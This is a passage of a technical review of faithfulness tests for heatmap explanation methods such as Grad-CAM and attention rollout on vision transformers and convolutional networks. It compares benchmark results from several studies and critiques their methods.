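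On real networks, Nishankar and colleagues found this test almost uninformative. In their August 2026 benchmark, the average correlation over 1,000 images ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks. The values for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Chance alone would produce the same spread, because they used 20 draws per image and correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19. A Friedman test found no significant evidence that some methods consistently rank above others across the networks (p = 0.57).

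This result applies to a single, not very favourable configuration. Each draw replaced 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. Because the pixels were drawn at random from the whole image, each subset removed much the same mixture, leaving little variation to correlate. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before testing it. This turns evidence against a class into evidence for it, which disadvantages any method with signed scores.

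The null result is also weaker evidence against the metric than it seems. The Friedman test treats the eight networks as repeated trials of the same comparison. If the best method differs from one network to the next, as Nishankar and colleagues argue from their localization and stability tests, the ranks can cancel out even when the metric is informative about each network. They also compare the averages with the spread for single images. But averaging 1,000 independent values with a spread of 0.23 would leave an uncertainty of only about 0.007, so some differences between the averages may be real. The practical advice still holds for these settings, especially for judging the map of a single image.

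A related test, the faithfulness estimate, removes pixels in the order of their scores instead of at random. It came closer to distinguishing between the methods, but its p-value was 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics, which Nishankar and colleagues treat as inconclusive. When Stassin and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on 2,000 photographs, their faithfulness metrics also did little to distinguish between the methods and barely agreed with each other.

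### When the network reacts to the mask

All of these tests depend on the assumption that covering a region only removes its information. But a photograph with black squares on it is unlike any image most networks were trained on, so the output may change because of the squares themselves rather than the missing information.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They painted patches black for the ResNet-50. For ViT-S they deleted the corresponding tokens after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens still carried their original positions. This works because attention accepts any number of tokens. A convolution needs a number at every position of the grid, so a programmer has to put something in the hole. (Swin can't simply drop tokens either, since its windows and its merging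 of 2 × 2 groups expect a full grid.)

As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

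Jain and colleagues then checked how this affects a removal test. They ranked image regions with LIME, which switches regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. On the ResNet-50, removing the top regions changed predictions at about the same rate whether the regions were ranked by the network's own explanation, by another network's or at random. On ViT-S, removing the top regions from the network's own explanation clearly changed the most predictions, and removing randomly ranked ones had little effect.

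This comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed. Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by also painting patches black for ViT-S, which was still much less biased than the ResNet-50, though more biased than with dropped tokens. So the architecture (or the way each network was trained) matters as well as the method of removal.

Other fills didn't solve the problem for the ResNet-50. Filling with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but left some information in the image, since the researchers could still roughly recognize many objects in completely blurred images.

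*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and states that one can discard tokens without causing any such bias, which is probably too strong. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan on which a ViT-B/16 switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas but leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias by how far the overall mix of predicted classes shifts when they remove patches at random. On one set of medical images, masking the patches inside the attention layers reduced this measure only from 0.170 to 0.150. Some of the shift may be legitimate, though, because hiding enough of a scan will sometimes hide the disease.

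Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute, a linear map applied to the logits, which brought the measure below 0.01. It is questionable for a deletion test because they train it to give the masked image the same class as the complete one, even though the prediction should change if the mask covers the evidence for that class. Any resulting explanation also describes the corrected network, not the original.

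Networks react so differently to masks that raw insertion and deletion scores mean little on their own, and scores from two networks can't be compared unless each comes with its own random-order baseline. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* reports insertion scores for a random order that range from 0.115 to 0.233 across four networks. Gradient times input did worse than the random order on one of them (0.194 against 0.233) but better on another (0.219 against 0.166), although its own two scores were similar.

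A random baseline also has to remove the same kind of unit as the method it is compared with. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel its own random score, so removing the top 10% takes about 26 scattered pixels out of each 256-pixel patch and damages the entire image at once. Most maps for transformers give neighbouring pixels similar scores, so removing the top-scored pixels takes out solid areas. This difference may be one reason random maps did so well in their cumulative tests. A random order of whole patches would be a fairer baseline.

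### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

A September 2026 study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the fill can matter within a single network. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. In the network, a vision transformer processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The researchers compared seven heatmap methods by removing patches and recording the network's confidence after every 5%. They filled the removed patches with an intensity far below anything in the test scans ("black"), one far above ("white") or the lowest intensity in the image. They also tested blocking attention to the patches instead, which has the same effect as dropping tokens.

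These are the deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods (lower is better):

| Order of removal | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats a random patch order by 0.008 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. Grad-CAM's own score barely changes between the two tests, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much damage the random order does. Someone who tested only with black patches would conclude that none of these methods works.

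In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, the same two methods lead under all four fills, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM always comes last. The fill mainly changes how far apart the methods are, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. The ranking isn't entirely secure, because the paper lists GMAR's score with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. When two methods score closely, their order can also depend on which part of the curve is measured. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout tie over the full curve, but rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30%.

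Their second warning is that raw attention and plain rollout ignore the class, while the deletion test is scored on a particular diagnosis. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than raw attention's 0.407. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using the class, not from tracing evidence better. That is plausible, although averaging may also have damaged the maps in other ways.

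Poolpol and colleagues advise using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific methods separately from the others, and testing a map quantitatively before interpreting it clinically. Their evidence comes from one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test samples correctly. They correctly note that a map should be faithful even to a weak network, but such a network's confidence curves start low, which makes the methods harder to distinguish.

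### Changing the network instead of the image

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 to address the problem that masked images may be unfamiliar to a network. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, several attribution methods did about as badly as a random ranking.

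Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version, removing a random half of the patches during training. The removal test could then distinguish the ResNet-50's own explanation from a random one. The retraining hardly changed how ViT-S responded to dropped tokens, so they consider it unnecessary for that model.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original network recognized boats by their hulls, and a map correctly highlights the hulls. Once the hulls are removed, the new network can learn to use the water instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores poorly on ROAR. A map that traces boats precisely also leaves boat-shaped holes when those pixels are removed, and a network trained on thousands of such holes can learn to recognize them.

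In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, which leaves the image intact. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Stassin and colleagues measure the change by the correlation between the two maps. They also describe a variant that keeps the weights but explains a different, randomly chosen class. Raw attention and rollout always fail this variant because they produce the same map for every class.

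Failing the weight check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. A program that returned new random noise each time would pass, because two noise maps are uncorrelated. Grad-CAM passed, but when Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a VGG-16 that could not use part of the image, Grad-CAM still highlighted that part.

### Tests with a known answer

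Nishankar and colleagues suggest moving from such correlations to approximations of Shapley values or to images with known causes. Suppose a picture shows two boats, and either one is enough to give "boat" a score of 1. Removing one boat leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes one region at a time wrongly gives both boats zero importance. A Shapley value averages a region's contribution over every order of adding the regions. Whichever boat is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5.

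With 196 patches there are far too many orders to try them all, so Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample. A hundred random orders take about 19,600 runs of the network for one image, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. The calculation also needs a way to leave patches out. On average half the image is missing, so on a convolutional network the choice of fill affects the Shapley values as much as it affects a deletion score. Agreement with Shapley values is a fair test only for a map that is meant to divide up the score. A correct sensitivity map measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, so it should often disagree with them.

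FunnyBirds, which Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, uses computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The program can redraw the same bird without its beak, with ordinary background in its place instead of a grey rectangle. If the training images also include birds with missing parts, such a picture isn't unusual for the network.

Knowing how the birds differ isn't enough to know which differences a particular network uses. If both the beak and the tail identify a species, a network may rely on the beak alone, so the researcher has to remove parts and measure the effect. Here again, removing one of two redundant parts may have little effect because the network can use the other. The test scores whole parts, so it doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right pixels within a wing. It also requires a network trained on drawn birds, and a method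 that explains such a network well may do worse on one trained on photographs, where the evidence doesn't come in a handful of separate parts.

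## What the faithfulness tests have found

Removal scores also depend on the network and on what fills the removed regions, so the best evidence comes from studies that compare several methods on the same network and images. For vision transformers, these studies mostly agree that weighting attention by the gradient of a class score makes the attribution more faithful. Results for Grad-CAM are much less consistent. It beat rollout in one study and did no better than chance in another.

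### Several methods on the same network

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used their SaCo coefficient to compare ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. None of the ten was their own. SaCo runs from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about zero. These are the ImageNet averages with ten groups of pixels:

| Method | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' rule (attention times gradient, all layers) | 0.456 |
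| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first method (relevance times gradient, all layers) | 0.390 |
| ATTCAT (tokens times gradients, weighted by attention) | 0.363 |
| Partial LRP | 0.307 |
| Attention rollout | 0.245 |
| Raw attention | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.165 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.114 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.016 |
| Original LRP | 0.012 |

Methods that use attention generally did better, but raw attention was only slightly ahead of integrated gradients. To find out what made the difference, Wu and colleagues compared four variants:

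| Attention from | Without gradient | With gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.184 | 0.378 |
| All layers | 0.245 | 0.456 |

Using the gradient roughly doubled the score, and using every layer added less. Part of the gain from the gradient may come from information about which class the test will score, as Poolpol and colleagues suspected in their work on breast scans.

Wu and colleagues tested the version of Grad-CAM used by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which treats the attention heads of the last layer as channels. It starts from the same attention weights and gradients as the last-layer variant that scored 0.378. The main difference is that Grad-CAM averages each head's gradient over positions before multiplying, which seems to remove most of its faithfulness and would explain its low score. Changing the number of groups reordered the middle of the table, but Grad-CAM stayed below both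 raw attention and rollout with five, ten or twenty groups.

Conservative propagation, which holds the attention weights fixed, scored only 0.016. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal test, fixed attention did far better once they changed the rule for the ordinary linear layers, so the noise probably comes from those layers rather than from fixing the attention weights.

In 2026, Su and Luo tested four methods on ViT-B/16 by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. The methods included Chefer, Gur and Wolf's relevance method and AGCAM, both of which weight attention by class gradients. Each method's score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are zeroed first, minus the area when the most important are zeroed first, so higher is better.

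| Images | Rollout | Relevance propagation | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

BiCAM won, but Su and Luo proposed it themselves, so its small lead over AGCAM deserves some caution. On ImageNet, AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, lower is better). In BiCAM's favour, Su and Luo had chosen its settings for localization, not faithfulness.

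Rollout reached 70% of BiCAM's score on ImageNet, where one class usually dominates the picture, but only 32% on VOC and 41% on COCO. Rollout produces the same map for every class in a picture, so we would expect it to do worse on VOC and COCO, where pictures often contain several classes.

Wróbel and colleagues compared DAVE with gradient methods, LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method, but not with rollout or Grad-CAM. They set pixels to zero, starting with the least important, and plotted the class probability. DAVE had the flattest curves on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, and flatter is better in this order. Wróbel and colleagues show only the curves and did not test the reverse order, which could change the ranking. In Wu and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients came first in one order and last in the other. DAVE also averages 50 maps, which makes it smoother than a raw gradient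 map. Removing its lowest-ranked pixels probably takes out solid areas of background, while removing those of a noisy map leaves holes everywhere, including on the object.

Their other main test puts four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measures what share of the positive attribution falls on the photograph of the class being explained. An evenly spread map would score 25%.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
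|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first method | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

DAVE leads on all four networks, but by less than two points on ViT-B and DINO-B. The test measures localization, and a faithful map need not reach 100%, because in a transformer with global attention the other three photographs can also affect the score.

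Gradient-weighted attention does not always score best. In the SkipPLUS study, Mehri and colleagues dropped the tokens of removed patches instead of filling them in. On EVA Large, a bigger and newer transformer, the rule that topped the SaCo table fell behind Grad-CAM. Most of the methods that used rollout's matrix product did poorly. Multiplying small numbers over many layers can shrink the result to almost zero. One such method gave nearly all-zero maps on a ViT-Base and scored worse than a random order, but it was competitive on EVA Large, so this failure depends on the network.

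### Grad-CAM against rollout

Three studies of specialised images compare Grad-CAM directly with some form of rollout, and they disagree.

| | Wafer maps | Foot ulcers | Blood cells and breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ViT-Tiny, trained from scratch | convolutional network with a transformer in the middle | four pretrained transformers |
| Test images | 198 | 200 | 520 and 117 |
| Version of rollout | plain | formula not stated | weighted by gradients |
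| Grad-CAM layer | last encoder layer | not stated | not stated |
| Fill for removed pixels | zero, the wafer background | not stated | not stated |
| Better method | rollout, clearly | rollout, slightly | Grad-CAM on two networks, mixed on two |

Jia and colleagues published the wafer study in May 2026. A wafer map is a 64 × 64 grid that shows which chips on a silicon disc failed, and the network sorts these maps into nine classes, such as a ring of failures or a scratch. On ViT-Tiny, rollout had a deletion score of 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Rollout's insertion score was 0.689, compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.488 for Grad-CAM (higher is better).

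Rollout's result is strong, but Grad-CAM's may reveal very little about the method. A caption in the paper describes an example Grad-CAM map on ViT-Tiny as "blank, as expected for a non-CNN architecture". Like ViT-B/16, ViT-Tiny predicts the class from the class token, so a Grad-CAM map of the patch tokens leaving its last layer has to be blank. All pixels in a blank map tie, so the order of removal depends on how the program sorts ties. If the maps behind the score of 0.492 were also blank, the experiment compared rollout with no explanation. Computing Grad-CAM on the normalized tokens at the start of the last layer would have given a map worth testing.

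Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, outlined foot ulcers with a network that has convolutional layers on both sides of a six-layer transformer. They subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, which gave −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM. The difference is small (d = −0.15, about a seventh of a standard deviation) and barely significant (p = 0.038). They had found p = 0.058 with 50 images before they enlarged the sample to 200. Adding data after a result narrowly misses significance makes a false positive more likely than the final p-value suggests.

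Both scores are also negative, so neither method beat chance if Asare and colleagues used the same fill for deletion and insertion. With the same fill, deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as inserting a random 70%, so a random order should have equal areas in both tests and a difference of about zero. On ViT-Tiny in the wafer study, the random order scored 0.480 on both. Asare and colleagues don't report a random baseline, so the comparison with chance is an inference.

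Another reason not to rely on this study is that when Asare and colleagues retrained the network without its transformer, it outlined ulcers just as well, with an overlap score of 0.808 compared with 0.804 for the complete network. The complete network may still use its transformer, but it also has connections that carry information around it, and rollout can't show that information. Grad-CAM's map was better localized, with 87% of its total brightness on the wound compared with 10% for rollout, but its faithfulness score was slightly worse.

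The evidence for Grad-CAM comes from Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned four transformers to recognise eight types of blood cell, and again to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Their DINO network, which had learned from images without labels before this fine-tuning, gave the clearest result:

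| Network | Blood cells, deletion | Blood cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

(Each cell gives Grad-CAM first and gradient-weighted rollout second.)

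Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout across all architectures, but in their own results it won every comparison only on DINO and DeiT. On ViT and Swin, rollout had the better deletion score on both sets of images. They also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four networks to explain. That is much harder to establish, because the networks differ in size as well as training, and there is no baseline with pixels removed in random order to show how each network reacts to missing pixels.

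### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that "Grad-CAM" meant something different in each study. Wu and colleagues applied it to attention heads, Asare and colleagues to convolutional activations, and Jia and colleagues probably to tokens with no gradient. Barekatain and Glocker give too little detail to tell what they applied it to, but their maps for DINO clearly weren't blank.

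The choice of rollout version is a weaker explanation, because Barekatain and Glocker used gradient-weighted rollout, which should have performed better than the plain version, and Grad-CAM still outperformed it on DINO.

The choice of test accounts for part of the conflict. Grad-CAM won six of Barekatain and Glocker's eight insertion comparisons, tied one and lost one, but it won only four of the eight deletion comparisons. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* tested 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and found the same tendency in a more extreme form. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided integrated gradients, which works on individual pixels, had the best deletion score (0.038) and a mediocre insertion score (0.279).

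A coarse map reveals a whole region of the object early, which improves its insertion score. In the deletion test, a pixel-level map removes scattered pixels, and the resulting holes can sharply reduce a network's confidence even if those pixels carried little evidence. On that benchmark's ViT-Base, Grad-CAM again came first for insertion but fourth for deletion, so a study that reported only one of the two tests could make it look excellent or poor, depending on the test.

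The size and shape of the target could matter too. A smooth blob fits a blood cell in the middle of a picture better than a thin scratch on a wafer. Jia and colleagues' results for rollout show some effect like this, with scores of 0.073 for a cluster in the centre, 0.094 for a ring at the edge and 0.348 for scratches. They don't break down Grad-CAM's scores on ViT-Tiny in the same way, so we can't tell whether the shape of the target changes which method is better.

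The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate. Jia and colleagues also tested a pretrained ViT-Tiny on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, where it had to tell good items from defective ones. Rollout's deletion score was a poor 0.770, but the images, the task and the number of classes had also changed. The network may still classify an object as defective after parts of it are deleted, which would keep the score high for any method.

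### Does it help to read the network's own mechanism?

Jia and colleagues use their results to support what they call the native-readout hypothesis, the broader idea that a method's measured faithfulness is limited by its "structural distance" from the way the network reaches its decision. They place rollout close to a transformer's mechanism and Grad-CAM, which works backwards from gradients, further away. They present the hypothesis as a guide to compatibility rather than a law.

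Their main evidence compares rollout on ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM on three other networks. As a control, they also applied RISE, which covers the image with 4,000 random masks and averages them according to the network's confidence, without using anything inside the network. All of these are deletion scores from one trained copy of each network:

| Network and method | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Blur fill |
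|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The main problem here is low resolution. Different reactions to zeroed pixels matter less, since the random scores are close to one another. ViT-Tiny cuts the wafer into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which gives rollout 256 cells. Swin's last grid is 2 × 2 at this image size, and the two convolutional networks would also end with four cells in their standard form. A four-cell map is too coarse to show a small cluster of failed chips, however well it matches the network's mechanism. The low RISE scores show that the evidence could be located.

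Comparing methods on ViT-Tiny alone avoids this problem, since the network, the images and the patch grid stay the same. The Grad-CAM control is therefore very important, and a blank map would seriously undermine it. Jia and colleagues attribute 42% of rollout's advantage to reading attention directly, based on comparing Grad-CAM's 0.492 with 0.367 for last-layer attention. If Grad-CAM was blank, that share only measures how much better last-layer attention is than a blank map. The gap between last-layer attention and full rollout (0.367 against 0.211, each averaged over three training runs) doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, and it agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that using all the layers helps.

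Swin is a good test of whether the type of computation or the final grid decides which method works, because it computes with attention like ViT-Tiny but ends in a grid like a ResNet. Grad-CAM should work on Swin if the final grid decides, and fail if the type of computation does. On the wafers, Grad-CAM on Swin was only slightly better than a random order for deletion (0.440 against 0.475) and slightly worse for insertion (0.448 against 0.453). These results give little evidence that Grad-CAM explains Swin well, even though it can be computed there.

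On MVTec, Swin behaved more like the convolutional networks. Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin and the convolutional networks, while rollout lost to RISE on ViT-Tiny. But RISE was an unreliable basis for comparison there. Its score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.656 to 0.989 with a finer grid of masks, although the second figure comes from only 50 images.

The hypothesis also lacks a clear measure of distance. Before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet divides the logit, minus the bias, exactly across the last grid, whereas no transformer computes the averages and products that rollout uses. That would make Grad-CAM the closer method, but Jia and colleagues rank it as more distant. Adding gradients to attention should also increase the distance, and it nearly doubled the score in Wu and colleagues' tests. RISE, which doesn't use the mechanism at all, beat every other method on the wafers, perhaps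 partly because both RISE and the test zero pixels.

Blurring the removed pixels instead of zeroing them reversed much of the ranking, and ResNet-18 ranked first. Jia and colleagues accept that their result holds only for a particular fill. They recommend reporting the fill and comparing every map with a random order and with RISE. This advice seems sound and doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

### Typical failures

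| Method | Typical failure | Test that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a convolutional network | highlights areas that cannot affect the score, when the gradient varies across the grid | Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network with a dead zone |
| Grad-CAM on the last output of a class-token transformer | blank map | comparison with a random order, which Jia and colleagues ran |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | loses detail by averaging the gradient | SaCo: 0.114, against 0.378 without the averaging (Wu and colleagues) |
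| Raw attention | gives credit to patches whose content had little effect | SaCo: 0.184, against 0.378 with gradients (Wu and colleagues) |
| Attention rollout | same map for every class | patch removal on photographs with two classes (Su and Luo) |
| Attention times gradient | still highlights evidence for other classes | blurring in the order of a map for the wrong object, by Brocki and colleagues |
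| Relevance propagation | noisy scores when large shares cancel | Achtibat and colleagues' removal test with two rules for linear layers |
| Pixel-level gradient methods | scattered pixels that disrupt the network without revealing the object | good deletion but weak insertion scores in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* |

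## What each method requires of the architecture

Attention rollout can't run on ResNet-50, because the network has no attention matrices. Grad-CAM can run on ViT-B/16 in more than a hundred ways, and the original method doesn't specify which to use. Grad-CAM also runs on MaxViT and locates the object in nearly every photograph, but the proof that its scores split the logit doesn't hold for that network. These problems call for different responses, though people tend to describe them all by saying that a method "does not transfer". If a method can't be computed, the user finds out at once. If it has many versions, the user has to pick one and report the choice. If its justification no longer holds, the user gets no warning, because the program still returns a normal-looking heatmap.

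Four hierarchical transformers, none of which has a class token, illustrate these differences. Swin limits attention to windows. PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values before each attention step. MaxViT alternates between attention inside windows and attention among tokens spaced evenly across the grid. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that requires less computation.

| | CAM and Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Relevance propagation |
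|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | a final grid, and for an exact split, average pooling plus one linear layer | a square attention matrix in every layer over the same tokens | a rule for every operation |
| ResNet-50 | exact | can't be computed | original rules work |
| ViT-B/16 | many versions, none exact | standard version, doubtful premises | competing rules for attention |
| Swin | exact on the normalized final grid | no standard version | needs a rule for patch merging |
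| PVT-v2 | runs, exact only with the right readout | no standard version | needs a rule for the shrunken keys and values |
| MaxViT | runs, but scores sum to zero before the ReLU | no standard version | needs rules for its mix of convolution and attention |
| EfficientViT | runs, but locates objects badly | network never forms the matrix | needs a rule for linear attention |

### Which networks end the way CAM assumes

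Source code is the easiest place to check whether a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer*, the model normalizes each token, averages the token grid and applies one linear layer. Grad-CAM is therefore exact on Swin if it uses the token grid after that normalization.

MaxViT also averages its final grid, but in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.maxvit*, the result then passes through a normalization, a linear layer, a tanh (which squashes each number to between −1 and 1) and another linear layer. A convolutional network can also lack the right final layers. ConvNeXt, from 2022, averages before normalizing by default, according to a copy of the *timm* library on Hugging Face. A setting reverses the order, but the original pretrained weights use the default.

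| Network | From the final grid to the logit | Does Grad-CAM split the logit? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | average, linear | yes |
| Swin | normalize, average, linear | yes, after the normalization |
| ConvNeXt | average, normalize, linear | no |
| MaxViT | average, normalize, linear, tanh, linear | no |
| ViT-B/16 | normalize the class token, linear | no |

Two cells are enough to show what the order changes. Suppose they hold the vectors (6, 0) and (0, 8), so their average is (3, 4). Let the network divide this average by its length, 5, and use the first entry as the score, which is 0.6. (This leaves out the other parts of layer normalization.) The gradient is the same at both cells, (0.064, −0.048), and Grad-CAM gives

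$$0.064\cdot 6 = 0.384, \qquad -0.048\cdot 8 = -0.384$$

The two cells' scores add up to zero, not to the class score of 0.6, because they show which cell moves the average towards the class relative to the other. If both cells held (3, 4), the class score would still be 0.6, but the map would be blank.

Such a comparison can still locate an object well. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell on the object in every test image for ConvNeXt-B and MaxViT-S, as it did for Swin-B. A localization test therefore can't show whether the map still divides the logit among image locations.

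The name of an architecture doesn't always determine its readout either. One vision transformer in *timm*, also copied on Hugging Face, can use either a class token or average pooling, and can normalize after pooling instead of before it. The same Grad-CAM code could produce an exact, inexact or blank map on this network, depending on the settings and the layer.

### Rollout without a square matrix

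Rollout mixes each attention matrix with the identity and multiplies the results across layers, which only works if every matrix is square and covers the same tokens. In Swin, patch merging turns 196 tokens into 49 between the last two stages. In PVT-v2, a layer may have 196 queries but only 49 keys, so its attention matrix is not square and can't be mixed with the identity.

A programmer could fix most of the problems with applying rollout to these networks. For Swin, one could set the attention between tokens in different windows to zero, divide each merged token's score equally among its four sources, and average the rows of all the final tokens instead of using the class token's row. Each step is reasonable, but other choices would be too. Nishankar and colleagues call rollout undefined on these networks, which is right in the sense that no standard version exists.

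EfficientViT raises a different problem. (The network here is the one that Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, designed for high-resolution images. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *EfficientViT*, gave the same name to another network.) In general, linear attention computes the output for token i as

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^{\top} v_j}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^{\top}}$$

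where φ is a simple function of the queries and keys. The sums over j are the same for every token, so the network computes them once and never compares tokens pair by pair. That saves a lot of computation on large images, but it also means that there is no attention matrix to read. One could still recover the weight of token j for token i by dividing $\phi(q_i)\phi(k_j)^{\top}$ by the denominator. Rollout could then use weights that are mathematically implied by the network but that it never calculates.

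### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. It included ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, two sizes of EfficientViT, and MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolution with attention. It compared 13 methods: six based on input gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, rollout, AttnLRP, and three that mask parts of the image (occlusion, RISE and LIME). Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16.

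Every method explained the predicted class on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes object outlines. The CAM methods used the final grid, except on ViT-B/16, where they used the normalized tokens at the start of the last block to avoid zero gradients.

The pointing score is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the object's bounding box. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and choosing a pixel at random scored about 0.61. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. An even map would score 0.18. The benchmark applied the stricter measure to six of the methods, including VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

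| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
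| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score on Swin, but only 51% of its map's brightness falls on the object, and no method exceeds 60% on any network. This is partly because a 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to follow an object's outline. But VarGrad works at the pixel level and still never exceeds 58%, so low resolution can't be the whole explanation. The networks may also use some of the background.

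The pointing scores may come from fewer images than the paper states. In the columns for PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 scores end in an even digit. This would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images but expected with 50, because each image would add 0.02 to the score. With 50 images, the difference between 0.55 and 0.61 could be due to chance. A score of 0.55 would still be far below 0.98, and the exact outlines confirm that Grad-CAM does badly on EfficientViT-B2.

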